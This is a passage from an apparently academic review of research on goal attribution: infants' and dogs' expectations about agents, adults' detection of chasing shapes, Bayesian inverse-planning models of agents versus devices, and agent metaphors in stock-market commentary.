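"Variation" covers two things here. In free variation, something switches between equally good routes although nothing around it has changed, as Csibra's box did. In forced variation, the route changes because an obstacle has changed, as when the brick wall became wider and the block went further out. Biro and colleagues list free variability and adjustment to the situation as separate cues, but many discussions don't distinguish them.

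The principle of rational action predicts forced variation, because the most efficient route changes when the obstacle does. It does not predict free variation, because it doesn't determine which of two equally good routes an agent will take. Free variation may instead be a cue to agency, because it shows that the thing can move in more than one way. If so, Csibra's result is compatible with a version of the agent-first position in which infants identify an agent from the two routes, then infer its goal from the efficiency of both. But his experiment does count against the idea that infants must first recognise an agent by its appearance.

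Free variation is also easier for a mindless object to produce, since even the marble in the bowl reaches the bottom by many paths.

A program may vary its route only when forced to. If it always selects the most efficient route and settles ties by a fixed rule, it will take the same route every time and look like the box with one route until something fails.

### How well the findings hold up

Studies have repeatedly replicated the basic looking-time result from Woodward's test, including with non-human agents. In *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, nine-month-olds again looked longer when such an agent took its old path to a new object. But on the first trial after the swap, before the agent reappeared from behind a screen, the infants tended to look towards where the goal object had been. They seemed to expect the agent to go to the old location, yet to be surprised afterwards when it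 went to the new object there.

A glance at the right place before an event is stronger evidence of a prediction than a long look afterward. The evidence for human hands is better. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* (Robson and Kuhlmeier, 2016) reports that infants watching Woodward's test look ahead to the toy the hand will reach for.

The evidence is also less settled for infants under about five months. Robson and Kuhlmeier describe mixed results at this age and say the infants' own experience may play a role. Three-month-olds who had picked up toys with Velcro mittens later expected a person wearing the same mittens to keep reaching for the same toy. Infants who had not used the mittens did not expect this, even if they had watched someone else use them.

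Infants may not need experience with reaching, however, if they see enough variation. Woo and colleagues (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, found that three-month-olds learned that a person was reaching for an object after seeing her reach for it wherever it was. If the object had always been in one place, she could have been reaching for the object or for that place. Luo (2011) likewise found that three-month-olds attributed a goal to a non-human agent that moved by itself, took several routes to the same goal and changed direction to reach it. Because the agent showed all of these cues at once, the result can't show which of them the infants needed.

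The evidence that self-propulsion alone leads infants to attribute goals is weaker than the five-month-olds' self-moving box might suggest. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* lists eight studies whose results suggest that simple self-started motion is neither sufficient nor necessary for infants to attribute a goal or a social cause. Most of the data come from control conditions, which may be why they have attracted little attention.

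*Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (2025) reports an experiment that supports the role of efficiency in goal attribution. The researchers had failed to find that 12-month-olds understand helping as making another agent's task easier, so they checked whether the infants at least attributed a goal to the agent being helped. A helper removed an obstacle, and the agent then went to its object either directly or by an unnecessary detour. The 24 infants looked longer at the detour, for 17.32 seconds on average. The Bayes factor was 323.59, meaning the data were over 300 times more probable if infants look longer at the inefficient action than if they do not. This is much stronger statistical evidence than most of the earlier experiments provide, but it concerns efficiency at 12 months and does not address younger infants' need for varied routes.

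### Dogs watching a robot

Gedai and colleagues adapted Woodward's test for dogs. They divided 80 dogs into four groups of 20, and each dog first watched either a woman or a robot. One group saw the woman walk around the room. A second saw a robot that came when called and stayed on command. A third saw a robot that started, stopped and changed speed by itself. For the fourth, screens hid every start, stop and turn, so the dogs saw the robot move only at constant speed. The robots were a remote-controlled car and a small rolling device, and neither looked like an animal.

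The actor then approached one of two objects ten times, always by the same route, after which the experimenter swapped the objects. Before the actor turned towards either object, the dogs looked longer at the one it had been visiting (p < 0.001). They also looked longer at that object when the actor went to the other one than when the actor returned to it. These patterns did not differ significantly between the four groups.

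Gedai and colleagues conclude that dogs use general signs of animacy to attribute goals to things other than people. The fourth group is evidence against this, because those dogs had seen no such signs at first but behaved like the rest. The researchers suggest that these dogs began to see the robot as animate when it set off by itself during the ten visits, and they recommend a stricter control in which something visibly sets the robot moving. A simpler possibility is that the ten visits made one object more interesting, so the dogs looked at it without expecting anything of the robot.

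The actor had no obstacle to avoid and never varied its route before the test, so we can't tell from the experiment whether dogs use efficiency or equifinality. If the dogs did attribute a goal, they may have relied on selectivity, since the actor always left the other object alone. Earlier results also conflict. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2014) found that dogs expected a person, but not a box pushed with a hidden stick, to keep going to the same object. Lonardo and colleagues (2024) found that dogs watching videos seemed more likely to expect both human and inanimate actors to return to the same place.

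## Adults watching shapes chase and move through mazes

Unlike infants and dogs, adults can answer questions, and psychologists have used their answers to study two ways people may attribute goals. A person may simply see that one dot is chasing another, much as she sees that a dot is red, or she may work out the goal by asking what would make the dot's path sensible. Both are possible when people watch a shape on a screen, but people who know software only from a log see nothing move. If goal attribution depended on seeing, their talk of what a routing program is "trying" to do would be mostly a figure of speech.

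### Finding a chase in a crowd of discs

Much of the research on seeing goals concerns chasing. One shape, the "wolf", pursues another, the "sheep", and viewers report or detect the pursuit. In *The psychophysics of chasing*, Gao, Newman and Scholl (2009) showed that the impression of chasing depends on how directly the wolf pursues the sheep. A "heat-seeking" wolf always heads straight for the sheep, and "chasing subtlety" is their term for how far a wolf departs from that direct course. They also found that the impression depends on whether and how the shapes face each other.

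A wolf can stray far from a direct, heat-seeking path and still be chasing the sheep. If its heading is always off by an angle θ, it approaches a stationary sheep at cos θ times its own speed. That is 87 per cent of full speed at 30 degrees, half at 60 degrees and zero at 90 degrees. A wolf that is always 60 degrees off course will therefore still catch the sheep, but it will take twice as long as one that heads straight there. Viewers who rely on directness as a cue could easily miss the chase.

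The most direct chase isn't always the most efficient, either. Suppose the sheep runs in a straight line at half the wolf's speed, at right angles to the wolf's initial line of sight. The wolf catches it fastest by aiming 30 degrees ahead of it and cutting it off. A heat-seeking wolf, which always turns towards the sheep's current position, runs in a curve and takes about 15 per cent longer. By the principle of rational action, the wolf that cuts the sheep off provides better evidence of a goal, although its chase is subtler. Many experiments have used only heat-seeking wolves. *Realistic and complex visual chasing behaviors trigger the perception of intentionality* (2023) tested several other kinds of pursuit and, as its title indicates, found that viewers can see intention in these too.

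Finding a chase takes effort. In studies of visual search, researchers often measure the search slope, which is the extra time people need for each item added to the display. The slope is near zero when people look for a red dot among green ones, because the red dot stands out however many green dots there are. *Linking perceptual animacy to attention* (2013) reports that how accurately and quickly people detected a chase depended on the number of objects on the screen. The slope was twice as steep as when people looked for objects of identical colour. Finding matching colours also requires comparing objects, and ten objects make 45 pairs, so the difficulty of finding a chase can't come only from having to compare objects with one another.

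Once shapes seem directed at something, though, people find them hard to ignore. Van Buren, Uddenberg and Scholl (2016), in *Animacy & Action*, had people move a cursor to collect dots of "food". Participants did worse when several dart-like shapes turned to face the cursor, although the darts were irrelevant to the task. This is consistent with the effortful search if people need attention to find which shapes are interacting, but not to feel the effect afterwards.

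*Chasing the supernatural*, a conference abstract, describes an experiment in which people steered a sheep with the mouse and had to spot the wolf among identical moving discs before it caught the sheep. Those who reported spiritual or supernatural experiences did worse than the others. If readiness to believe in hidden agents came from unusually sharp detection of chases, they should have done better. The finding is a correlation and is not evidence about software, but it is a reason not to treat detection scores as a measure of how readily someone attributes goals in general.

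The surroundings also affect the impression. In *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality*, Tremoulet and Feldman (2006) asked people to judge whether a moving object looked alive. Ratings rose when a stationary dot lay on the object's path, apparently because the object seemed to be reacting to the dot, and fell when the object hit a rectangle in a way that seemed to explain its motion physically.

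This need not conflict with the finding that infants attributed a goal to the struck circle. The collision seemed to explain the movement the adults saw, but the push did not explain the circle's path over the columns. The adults were also rating whether something was alive, not predicting where it would go next. Tremoulet and Feldman think the two questions are closely connected. They conclude that seeing something as alive involves, and may even require, attributing some minimal mental capacity to it. If so, an observer who is sure that a program isn't alive could still attribute a goal to it, but she would have to do so without the impression that it is alive.

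### Chases between the ends of lines

Van Buren, Gao and Scholl (2016), in *The 'Units' of Perceived Animacy*, tested whether a chaser has to be a separate object for people to detect the chase. In one condition, one disc (the wolf) chased another (the sheep) among several discs that moved at random. In the other, the wolf and the sheep moved in the same way, but a thin line connected each of them to one of the randomly moving discs, so that each became one end of a larger object. People were extremely bad at detecting the chase when the lines were there.

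When people described what they saw in the first experiment, they mentioned mental states much less often if line ends did the chasing. They might have noticed the chase but thought it silly to say that the end of a line wants something, so in the second experiment, new participants only had to detect chasing. In comparison displays, the wolf chased an invisible mirror image of the sheep, which preserved the simple features of the wolf's movement but removed any visible pursuit. People were much better at telling real chases from mirror chases when the discs were separate. In the third experiment, attaching a line to only the wolf or only the sheep was enough to impair detection.

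Van Buren and colleagues suggest that the visual system may be biased to see only separate objects as alive, because animate things are rarely attached to larger inanimate ones.

A disembodied system has no boundary of this kind. When a network program routes messages around a broken link, the behaviour that looks purposeful is spread over several machines and many messages, and a log shows it only as lines of text. If even a thin line between two discs makes a chase hard to see, there is little reason to expect a log to create the visual impression. A display could restore it if a designer drew each message as a dot moving across a map of the network, because a viewer could then see the dot swerve around a dead link. But the dot would be an object only because the designer drew it that way, and a different drawing of the same traffic could remove the impression. The moving tip of a price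 chart is also the end of a line, which may matter for how people respond to charts and tables.

This result has limits. Participants had to find a chase in a crowd, and the line connecting the wolf to something that moved at random was also a distraction. A person watching a single system doesn't have to find it among others. The experiment also tested only one goal, chasing, and did not test whether people can attribute a goal to something unbounded when they have time to think about what it does.

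### Working backwards from a path

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, treated the thinking as a calculation. Planning starts with a goal and arrives at actions. Inverse planning starts with the actions and asks which goal would make them a good plan. By Bayes' rule,

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

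The last term is the prior, how likely each goal was before the observer saw anything happen. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability that something with this goal would act this way in these surroundings. The likelihood incorporates the principle of rational action by making efficient actions more probable than wasteful ones.

To calculate the likelihood, the model needs a cost for every move. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used, a step up, down or sideways costs 1, a diagonal step costs √2, and standing still also costs 1, until the agent reaches its goal. The agent usually takes the cheapest way but sometimes doesn't. If C(a) is the expected total cost of reaching the goal when the next action is a, then

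P(a) ∝ exp(−β C(a)),

where a high β means that the agent rarely departs from the best action and a low β means that it often does.

Suppose a wall with a gap blocks the agent's way. Going around the wall instead of through the gap takes 3 more units of effort if the agent is heading for B, but no more if it is heading for A. If we treat the choice as a single step between two options, an agent heading for A goes around with probability 1/2, and one heading for B with probability 1/(1 + e^(3β)). With β = 0.5, the second probability is 0.18, so the detour favours A by about 2.7 to 1. With β = 2, it favours A by about 200 to 1. The detour is therefore much stronger evidence for A if the observer believes that the agent seldom wastes effort (a higher β).

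In the first experiment, 16 people watched a small circle move across a grid 17 squares wide and nine high. The screen showed three possible goals, A, B and C, and a wall between the circle's start and at least two of them. The animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. When the wall had no gap and the circle went around it, people rated A and B about equally likely. When the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to B and the circle still went around, they rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The circle's latest steps were consistent with both goals, so people must have taken into account the route it did not use.

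Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with three versions of inverse planning and a simpler rule. In the first version, the agent has one fixed goal. In the second, its goal can change along the way. In the third, it may have a subgoal, a place to visit before the final goal. The simpler rule is based only on the circle's latest movement, and the inferred goal is whatever the circle has just moved towards.

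They ran two more experiments. In one, another 16 people saw a longer path and then judged which goal the circle had at an earlier moment. In the other, 23 people watched complete journeys and then rated which of two routes the same agent was more likely to take from a new starting point. The correlations with people's average judgements were as follows.

| Account of the goal | Judging during the journey | Judging an earlier moment afterwards | Predicting a route from a new start |
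|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Final goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Whatever the last step approached | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule's score of 0.96 in the first experiment is a reason for caution about inverse planning. The rule involves hardly any planning, yet it predicted people's judgements almost as well as the best planning model, because the circle's last step pointed at the right goal in most of the animations. The case for inverse planning rests on the animations in which the last step didn't point at the right goal, such as the one with the unused gap, where the rule rated A and B about equally but people rated them differently.

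The experiment with new starting points is the most relevant to goal attribution because it measured people's predictions. It is also the one that involves equifinality, as Baker and colleagues note, citing Heider. Participants saw up to four journeys to the same end point from different places. In some sets, every journey passed through the same square although a shorter route was open. People then expected the agent to pass through that square from a new start too, and their confidence grew with each journey they saw. When a wall made the detour necessary, they expected the direct route from the new start. So a place that something repeatedly reaches from different starts looks like a goal, unless constraints explain why it goes there.

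Any path can be explained by a long enough list of subgoals. For example, a person who wanders home from work might have wanted to visit every corner she passed. Under Bayes' rule, each extra subgoal lowers the prior probability, so a complicated goal is more probable than a simple one only if it explains much more of the path. This penalty makes it harder to fit a goal to just any path, as independent measures of effort do when an observer judges efficiency in an abstract space.

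The version of the model with changing goals best matched people's judgements in two experiments, and the version with subgoals did so in the third. The researchers fitted the value of β separately each time. They also gave the model the map and the penalties for moving. They didn't tell participants these penalties, but assumed they had similar ones in mind, which is a reasonably safe assumption in a maze. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), by the same three researchers, had already used this approach to predict what an agent would do when its constraints changed, again in a small world that an observer could take in at a glance.

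### Keys, gems and lettered blocks

The formula needs only states, moves and costs, so it can be applied to any abstract space, not just a physical one, if observers know enough about it. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) gave people two puzzles that are somewhat closer to such abstract spaces.

In Doors, Keys & Gems, an agent moves through a maze to collect one of three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key works only once, so progress depends on the keys that remain as well as the agent's position. An agent can therefore move closer to a gem while making it impossible to reach. In one animation, the agent unlocked the first of two doors on the way to the red gem before collecting the other keys it needed, and got stuck.

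The 18 participants included in the analysis recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the agent opened the first door, although they could tell that the agent would never reach it. At that moment, a standard inverse-planning model, which assumes that the agent considers the whole puzzle before each move, shifted towards the yellow gem. Only the yellow gem was still within reach, and an agent that had planned ahead wouldn't have wasted the key if it wanted the red one.

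Alanqary and colleagues explained people's answers with a model of an agent that makes mistakes. The agent plans a limited number of steps ahead, carries out that plan and then plans again. Occasionally it does something it didn't intend. Across 16 animations, the model's inferences correlated with people's average judgements at 0.87. People evidently could infer a goal without seeing the agent succeed, or even act efficiently overall, as long as its actions would seem efficient to someone who hadn't looked far enough ahead.

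The other puzzle, Block Words, is less like a maze. An agent stacks lettered blocks into a tower that spells a word from top to bottom, and observers know that the word is one of five. Each state is an arrangement of blocks, and the number of moves between two states is the number of blocks the agent has to pick up and put down. Observers have to work this number out because it isn't visible as a distance on the screen. For instance, a block at the bottom of a tower may be close to where it has to go, but the agent must first move every block on top of it.

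In one animation, the agent stacked the letters P-A-E-R. The 27 participants included in the analysis took "pear" to be the goal as soon as the letters were in place. The standard model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves than "pear" to reach from "paer". The full model, which allows for the agent temporarily having a misspelling in mind, gave "pear", as the participants did. Across all the animations, its correlation with participants' judgements was 0.86.

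So people could attribute goals in a space where the number of moves mattered more than the length of a path. But they used more than efficiency to do it. They preferred "pear" to a word that was fewer moves from "paer" because they knew what kind of mistake produces "paer". Someone reading a program's log may lack this knowledge, or may apply knowledge of human mistakes to a system that fails in other ways.

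Alanqary and colleagues also asked participants whether the agent had made a mistake in each of the last two animations. When there was one, 81 per cent noticed it in the maze puzzle and 70 per cent in the block puzzle. In the block puzzle, people correctly identified unintended actions only a fifth of the time. They could often infer the right goal without being able to explain what had gone wrong. Working out a goal therefore need not involve deliberate reasoning, and Baker and colleagues likewise describe the process as unconscious and effortless. It differs from seeing a chase in the information it uses, which includes routes the agent didn't take and actions it couldn't take.

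Both puzzles still relied on animations, with visible blocks or a visible agent, and participants earned money for guessing the right goal from a short list. Someone reading a software log has no such list. Although the comparison between models mostly favored the full one, simpler models did slightly better in both puzzles on animations with unintended actions.

### Whether there is a goal at all

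Baker and colleagues told their participants that the circles were members of an intelligent alien species and, in the first experiment, that each alien was moving towards a goal. Alanqary and colleagues asked which gem or word was the agent's goal, and participants could choose one or more, or answer that they didn't know. These experiments provide good evidence about which goal people attribute, but very little about whether people would have attributed one to an unexplained dot, because the researchers had already told them or implied that there was a goal. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this and propose adding a higher level to the model, which would compare intentional action with other causes of movement.

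Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, worked out a calculation for this second question. They start from Dennett's idea that we can describe the same system either mechanically or in terms of what it wants. A "device", in their terms, is something we describe by a rule from inputs to outputs. An "agent" is something we describe by what it is trying to achieve. If both descriptions are equally likely at the start, then

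P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)].

Newton's laws explain why a stone falls in a parabola, and treating the stone as an agent that wants to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case because the mechanical description, "if it is too cold, turn on the heating", is about as simple as the goal, "keep the room at this temperature". AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, includes a network that can choose good moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

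Orseau and colleagues tried the calculation on a triangle in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Modelled as a device, the triangle chose each step by one of more than 10¹⁴ possible rules, based on what was in front of it and the step it had just taken. Modelled as an agent, it had one of the four balloons as its goal and usually took a best step towards that balloon. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report.

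| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have been enough | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | over 30 million to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

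The wasteful journey supports the agent description more strongly than the direct one does. It was longer and led to a balloon that was harder to reach, so a simple rule explained it less well. Efficiency matters in this calculation only to the extent that a goal explains the movement better than a reflex does. In a further trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The model classified it as an agent if goals were allowed to change, and as a device if they weren't.

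The answer also depends on which devices the observer can imagine. A rich enough language for describing devices can express the rule "work out the shortest way to the red balloon and take it". That rule is a device by definition but does everything the agent does. Orseau and colleagues note that in such a language, a device description need only be longer than the agent description by a fixed amount, at most the length of the planning program. To distinguish agents from devices, they suggest penalising descriptions that take a long time to compute, or taking the observer's limits and knowledge into account. Whether a system is an agent then depends on both the system and the observer. Dennett would accept this more readily than someone who thinks a goal must be represented inside the system.

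They were not modelling human psychology, and they say it would be informative to find out how closely their results match people's judgements. So the calculation shows what an ideal observer should conclude from certain assumptions, and people may conclude something different.

### Four detours and a stored route

The comparison between a box with a goal and a box with one fixed movement left out changing obstacles and prior beliefs. A small example can include both. Suppose a system makes three moves to get to a target, with three options each time. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 routes, and one of them is best. A system that moves at random takes the best route with a probability of 1/27. Suppose a goal-seeker, which sometimes slips, takes it with a probability of 0.8. If we see the system take the best route once, the odds in favour of the goal-seeker are

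0.8 ÷ (1/27) = 21.6 to 1.

Now suppose the system takes the best route in each of four trials, and a different obstacle makes that route different each time. If the trials are independent, the odds multiply to 21.6⁴, or about 218,000 to 1.

Four identical trials would give the same odds against a random mover, so this comparison doesn't yet show any benefit from variation. The benefit appears when the alternative is a device that stores one route and repeats it exactly. We don't know in advance which of the 27 routes it stores, so the probability that it stores the best one is 1/27. After that, it takes the best route every time for free. The goal-seeker has to avoid slipping on each trial. After four identical trials the odds are

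0.8⁴ ÷ (1/27) = 11 to 1,

which is lower than after one trial. Each further repetition multiplies the odds by 0.8, and after 15 identical successes they slightly favour the stored route. But if the obstacle changes and the system takes the new best route, a device with only one stored route is out of the running at once.

We have assumed that the observer knows the target. If the target could have been any of five, the odds favoring a goal-seeker over a random mover fall by a factor of about five, because a goal-seeker might have headed elsewhere. This reduction applies only once, because the target is the same in all four trials, so the odds are still above 40,000 to 1.

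Prior beliefs matter more for software than for aliens. Suppose an observer thinks that only one in a hundred systems like this one seeks a goal, so the starting odds are 1 to 99. The table shows the probability she should assign, after each success, to the system being a goal-seeker. The middle column compares a goal-seeker with a random mover, and the last column compares it with a system that follows a single stored route.

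| Successful trials | New obstacle each time, against a random mover | Same obstacle each time, against a stored route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 82% | 15% |
| 3 | 99% | 12% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 10% |

If she had started at even odds, she would have reached 96 per cent after the first success. Her low prior delays the attribution by about one trial. Even if she had started at one in a million, she would reach 82 per cent after five different obstacles. Repetition never convinces her. A person who is certain that software can't have goals starts at zero and stays there, however many detours the software takes.

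This may partly explain why the experiments with alien circles found such orderly judgements. Their instructions had removed the low prior, so participants only had to judge which goal a circle had. Someone told that the same circle is a computer process might need to see it take several detours before she treats its end state as a goal, even if she then infers the same goal in the same way.

For software, a stronger alternative to goal-seeking than random movement or a single stored route is a table in which an engineer has stored a route for every expected obstacle. Engineers fill in tables so that they work. If we therefore expect every entry to be correct, all four detours are certain given the table, and the odds are 0.8⁴, or about 0.41 to 1, slightly against the goal-seeker. If we instead had no idea how the table was made, the probability that all four entries were right would be only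 (1/27)⁴, and the odds would again be about 218,000 to 1 for the goal-seeker. When we expect the entries to be correct, testing more obstacles of the expected kinds would only shift the odds further towards the table. To tell the two apart, an observer needs an obstacle that they know nobody prepared for.

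## Commentators and investors describing stock prices

A stock index is a single number calculated from the share prices of many companies. It has no body and doesn't physically move, but commentators say that the Nasdaq, an index of several thousand shares, climbed, struggled or jumped. An index isn't software, but people know it much as they know a routing program, from figures on a screen and from what others say about them. If people attribute goals to things that move only through an abstract space, stock commentary is a likely place to find examples.

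In *Metaphors and the market*, Morris, Sheldon and colleagues (2006) divided metaphors for price changes into two kinds. An agent metaphor describes a change as the deliberate action of a person or animal, as in "the Nasdaq climbed higher". An object metaphor describes it as the movement of a lifeless thing under outside forces, as in "the Nasdaq dropped off a cliff". Either kind can describe a rise or a fall, since a hawk dives on purpose and the wind can blow a leaf upwards. They studied indices because a phrase like "Apple picked up its pace" might refer to the people who work at Apple, whereas readers wouldn't take a similar phrase about the Nasdaq to mean that the staff of all its companies acted together.

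Their main prediction came from Heider's distinction between personal and impersonal causality. If something lasting inside the mover causes a movement, we should expect the movement to continue, but one caused by an outside push may not. Daily stock prices are close to a random walk, in which today's change does not help to predict tomorrow's. So if the word "climbed" leads people to expect another rise, they have learned nothing useful about the market from it.

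### The same prices as a chart and as a table

In the first of four studies, 64 Cornell undergraduates read about six days of trading on the Nasdaq, three in which the index rose and three in which it fell. Each day came with a short comment, supposedly from a television commentator, which contained agent metaphors for some students, object metaphors for others and no metaphors for the rest. The day's prices, given at 15-minute intervals, appeared as a line on a chart for some students and as a row of numbers for others.

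The students then rated where the index would close the next day, from 1 (much lower) to 7 (much higher), with 4 meaning no change. They gave one rating for what the commentator thought, one for what his listeners would guess and one for what they themselves thought. Among students who saw charts, their own forecasts after a rise averaged 4.73 with agent metaphors, 4.28 with object metaphors and 4.37 with no metaphors. After a fall, the averages were 3.22, 3.73 and 3.95. The rating after rises minus the rating after falls measures how much the students expected trends to continue.

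| Whose forecast | Format | Agent metaphors | Object metaphors | No metaphors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The commentator's | Chart | 2.51 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| The commentator's | Table | 1.58 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| The listeners' | Chart | 3.11 | 1.81 | 1.57 |
| The listeners' | Table | 1.95 | 2.20 | 1.71 |
| The student's own | Chart | 1.51 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| The student's own | Table | 1.05 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

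On all three measures, agent metaphors increased students' expectation that the price trend would continue. When Morris and colleagues analyzed the two formats separately, the effect was significant on every measure for the chart but on none for the table.

But an effect can be significant in one group and not in another without the two groups differing significantly. The three-way interaction between metaphor, direction and format tests whether the format changed the effect. It was significant only for the listeners' forecasts (F(1,104) = 4.89, p < 0.05). It narrowly missed significance for the commentator's forecasts (p < 0.07) and was not significant for the students' own (p > 0.10).

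The reported sample size and degrees of freedom also don't match. Morris and colleagues had 64 participants in four groups (after combining the object and no-metaphor conditions), so these tests should have 60 error degrees of freedom, the number of participants minus the number of groups. The reported 104 would require 108 participants. Either one of the figures is wrong or the analysis counted some students more than once, so the significance levels are less certain than they look.

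The students may not have thought of the index as an agent at all. In a further analysis, Morris and colleagues took account of what each student believed the commentator thought, and the metaphors no longer had a significant effect on the student's own forecast (p = 0.47). Perhaps the students took "climbed" as a sign that an expert considered the rise meaningful. Morris and colleagues reply that such a reader would take the word that way equally with a chart or a table. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the difference between formats, which was not reliable for the students' own forecasts. Readers of a table may also pay more attention to the figures and less to the comment beside them.

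### What commentators said on CNBC

The next two studies examined the causes of metaphors rather than their effects. Research assistants read transcripts of *Business Center*, an evening programme on the American business channel CNBC, and classified every description of the day's change in three major indices. The first set of transcripts followed a long rise in the stock market, so commentators might have used lively verbs for rises merely because they expected them. To check this, Morris and colleagues repeated the study with transcripts from after a sustained fall.

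| | January to June 2000 | 30 October 2000 to 31 January 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 1,454 | 774 |
| Agent metaphors | 569 (39%) | 268 (35%) |
| Object metaphors | 433 (30%) | 150 (19%) |
| No metaphor | 452 (31%) | 356 (46%) |

In the first period, the more an index had gained, the larger the share of agent metaphors (r = 0.27) and the smaller the share of object metaphors (r = −0.33). These correlations are reliable but modest, with the size of the gain accounting for about 7 per cent of the variation in agent metaphors and 11 per cent in object metaphors.

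For the second period, Morris and colleagues reported regressions that controlled for how widely the index ranged during the day. Bigger gains again went with more agent metaphors (β = 0.33, p < 0.05) and fewer object metaphors (β = −0.62, p < 0.01). However, the model for agent metaphors as a whole was not significant and explained only 3.5 per cent of the variation.

They had also predicted that direction would matter less on unsteady days, when the index reversed. They used the day's range as a rough measure of unsteadiness and found the predicted effect for both kinds of metaphor in the first period, but only for object metaphors in the second.

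Much of this language is ordinary. For steady falls, "fell" or a close equivalent made up 31.4 per cent of the descriptions and "tumbled" another 16 per cent. For steady rises, "jumped" was the most common metaphor, at 12.4 per cent. A reporter can say that the index "fell" or "jumped" without thinking of a falling object or a jumping animal.

### Was the market trying to do something?

In the fourth study, Morris and colleagues showed 70 Stanford undergraduates charts of five days' trading and asked them to describe each one into a microphone in their own words, as if telling friends about it over the phone. Four of the charts showed a steady rise, an unsteady rise, a steady fall and an unsteady fall. Some students believed the charts showed the Nasdaq, which they were told reflected the local job market. Others believed the charts showed an index of energy futures, and that a rise meant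 shortages and blackouts.

Coders who had not seen the charts rated how far each description presented the movement as active and driven from within. Descriptions of rises averaged 2.71 and descriptions of falls 1.49. The ratings did not depend on whether a rise was good or bad news, so the students were not simply describing welcome events as actions. Descriptions of rises also did not sound more dramatic than descriptions of falls.

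Afterwards the students saw the charts again and rated how well several phrases matched their own interpretation. One phrase described the market as trying to do something. The students agreed with it much more for rises than for falls (F(1,57) = 116.05, p < 0.001), but the difference was smaller when the trend was unsteady.

This is the most direct evidence in the four studies that people think of an index as having a goal. But the students rated a phrase the researchers gave them, and they may have judged how apt it sounded. They also made no forecasts. Students in the first study did, but the experimenters supplied the metaphors. So we don't know whether people who spontaneously describe an index as trying to rise also expect it to behave as if it had that goal.

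### Going up is not the same as going efficiently

Morris and colleagues varied direction and steadiness, not efficiency and equifinality. A steady trend might seem efficient, since it gets from the opening price to the closing price with no wasted movement. If steadiness worked as a form of efficiency, a steady fall should have sounded more purposeful than an unsteady one. But among the students who thought they were describing the Nasdaq, the coders' average was lower for the steady fall (1.29) than for the unsteady one (1.63).

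Morris and colleagues have a better explanation. Living things can move uphill on their own and rocks can't, so any upward stretch suggests life, even a brief one during a decline. Upward movement, like self-propulsion, therefore suggests an agent but not any particular goal.

The cue is also odd here, because prices have no gravity to overcome. They go "up" because we call larger numbers higher and draw them nearer the top of the page. For currencies, even the direction is a choice, since a chart of the exchange rate between the euro and the dollar could show the same event as a climb or a drop, depending on which currency is priced in the other.

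The charts showed no obstacles, and the closest the data come to one is in how the students rated some verbs. On a seven-point scale, they rated "climbed" a better fit for an unsteady rise than a steady one (4.29 against 3.43), and "searched" a better fit for an unsteady fall than a steady one (2.74 against 2.22), though they did not think "searched" fitted either fall very well. These verbs suggest effort or looking for a way through, which is roughly what we would expect if people saw reversals as resistance.

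The forecasts in the first study have a similar limitation. People who attribute a goal to a movement should expect it to stop at the end state, not continue indefinitely. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that "The Nasdaq finally reached its 3000 target" is an agent metaphor that need not imply a further rise. The investor Benjamin Graham told readers to imagine the market as Mr Market, a manic-depressive salesman who asks too much one day and too little the next. Mr Market is certainly an agent, but it would be a mistake to expect him to keep going in the same direction.

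A metaphor may affect people's behaviour without leading them to attribute a goal. For example, Morris and colleagues cite research on Americans who thought of a thermostat as an accelerator pedal and turned it up too far, expecting the house to heat faster. They misunderstood the device as a kind of valve, without supposing that it wanted the house to be warm.

A metaphor can also be dead, meaning that people use it without thinking of its original sense. Prast, Sanders and Leonhard (2018) report in *Can Words Breed or Kill Investment?* that some linguists think frequent, automatic use drains a metaphor of its power, while others think the metaphors we use without noticing are the most powerful. Morris and colleagues suggest that a metaphor may be dead for an experienced commentator but alive for an inexperienced listener. They also concede that English may have more agent verbs for rises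 than for falls. If so, a commentator choosing common phrases at random would show the same pattern without attributing anything to the market.

### Later studies of markets as agents

Later researchers have extended these ideas, but nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between a chart and a table. Nicaise ran an experiment, described in *The market as a rational and responsible human being*, in which people read invented market commentary alongside neutral price charts. Liu (2022) reports in *Animal Spirits* that metaphors presenting the market as a rational person who knows where to go persuaded more readers to invest than metaphors of health or weather did.

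Liu noticed that the earlier work had not separated two ideas. People who see a stock as an agent might expect it to continue what it is doing, or they might expect it to rise because up is where stocks "want" to go. Both ideas predict a further rise after a rise, but after a fall the first predicts a further fall and the second predicts a recovery. Chinese offers a way to separate them, because speakers must put a classifier, a small word marking the type of noun, between a number and a noun. Stocks can take either of two classifiers, both pronounced *zhi*, one normally used for animals and the other for objects. After a fall, people were more likely to expect a recovery when the stock had the animal classifier. In the laboratory, though, this effect appeared only when participants had first read sentences that brought the classifier's meaning to mind.

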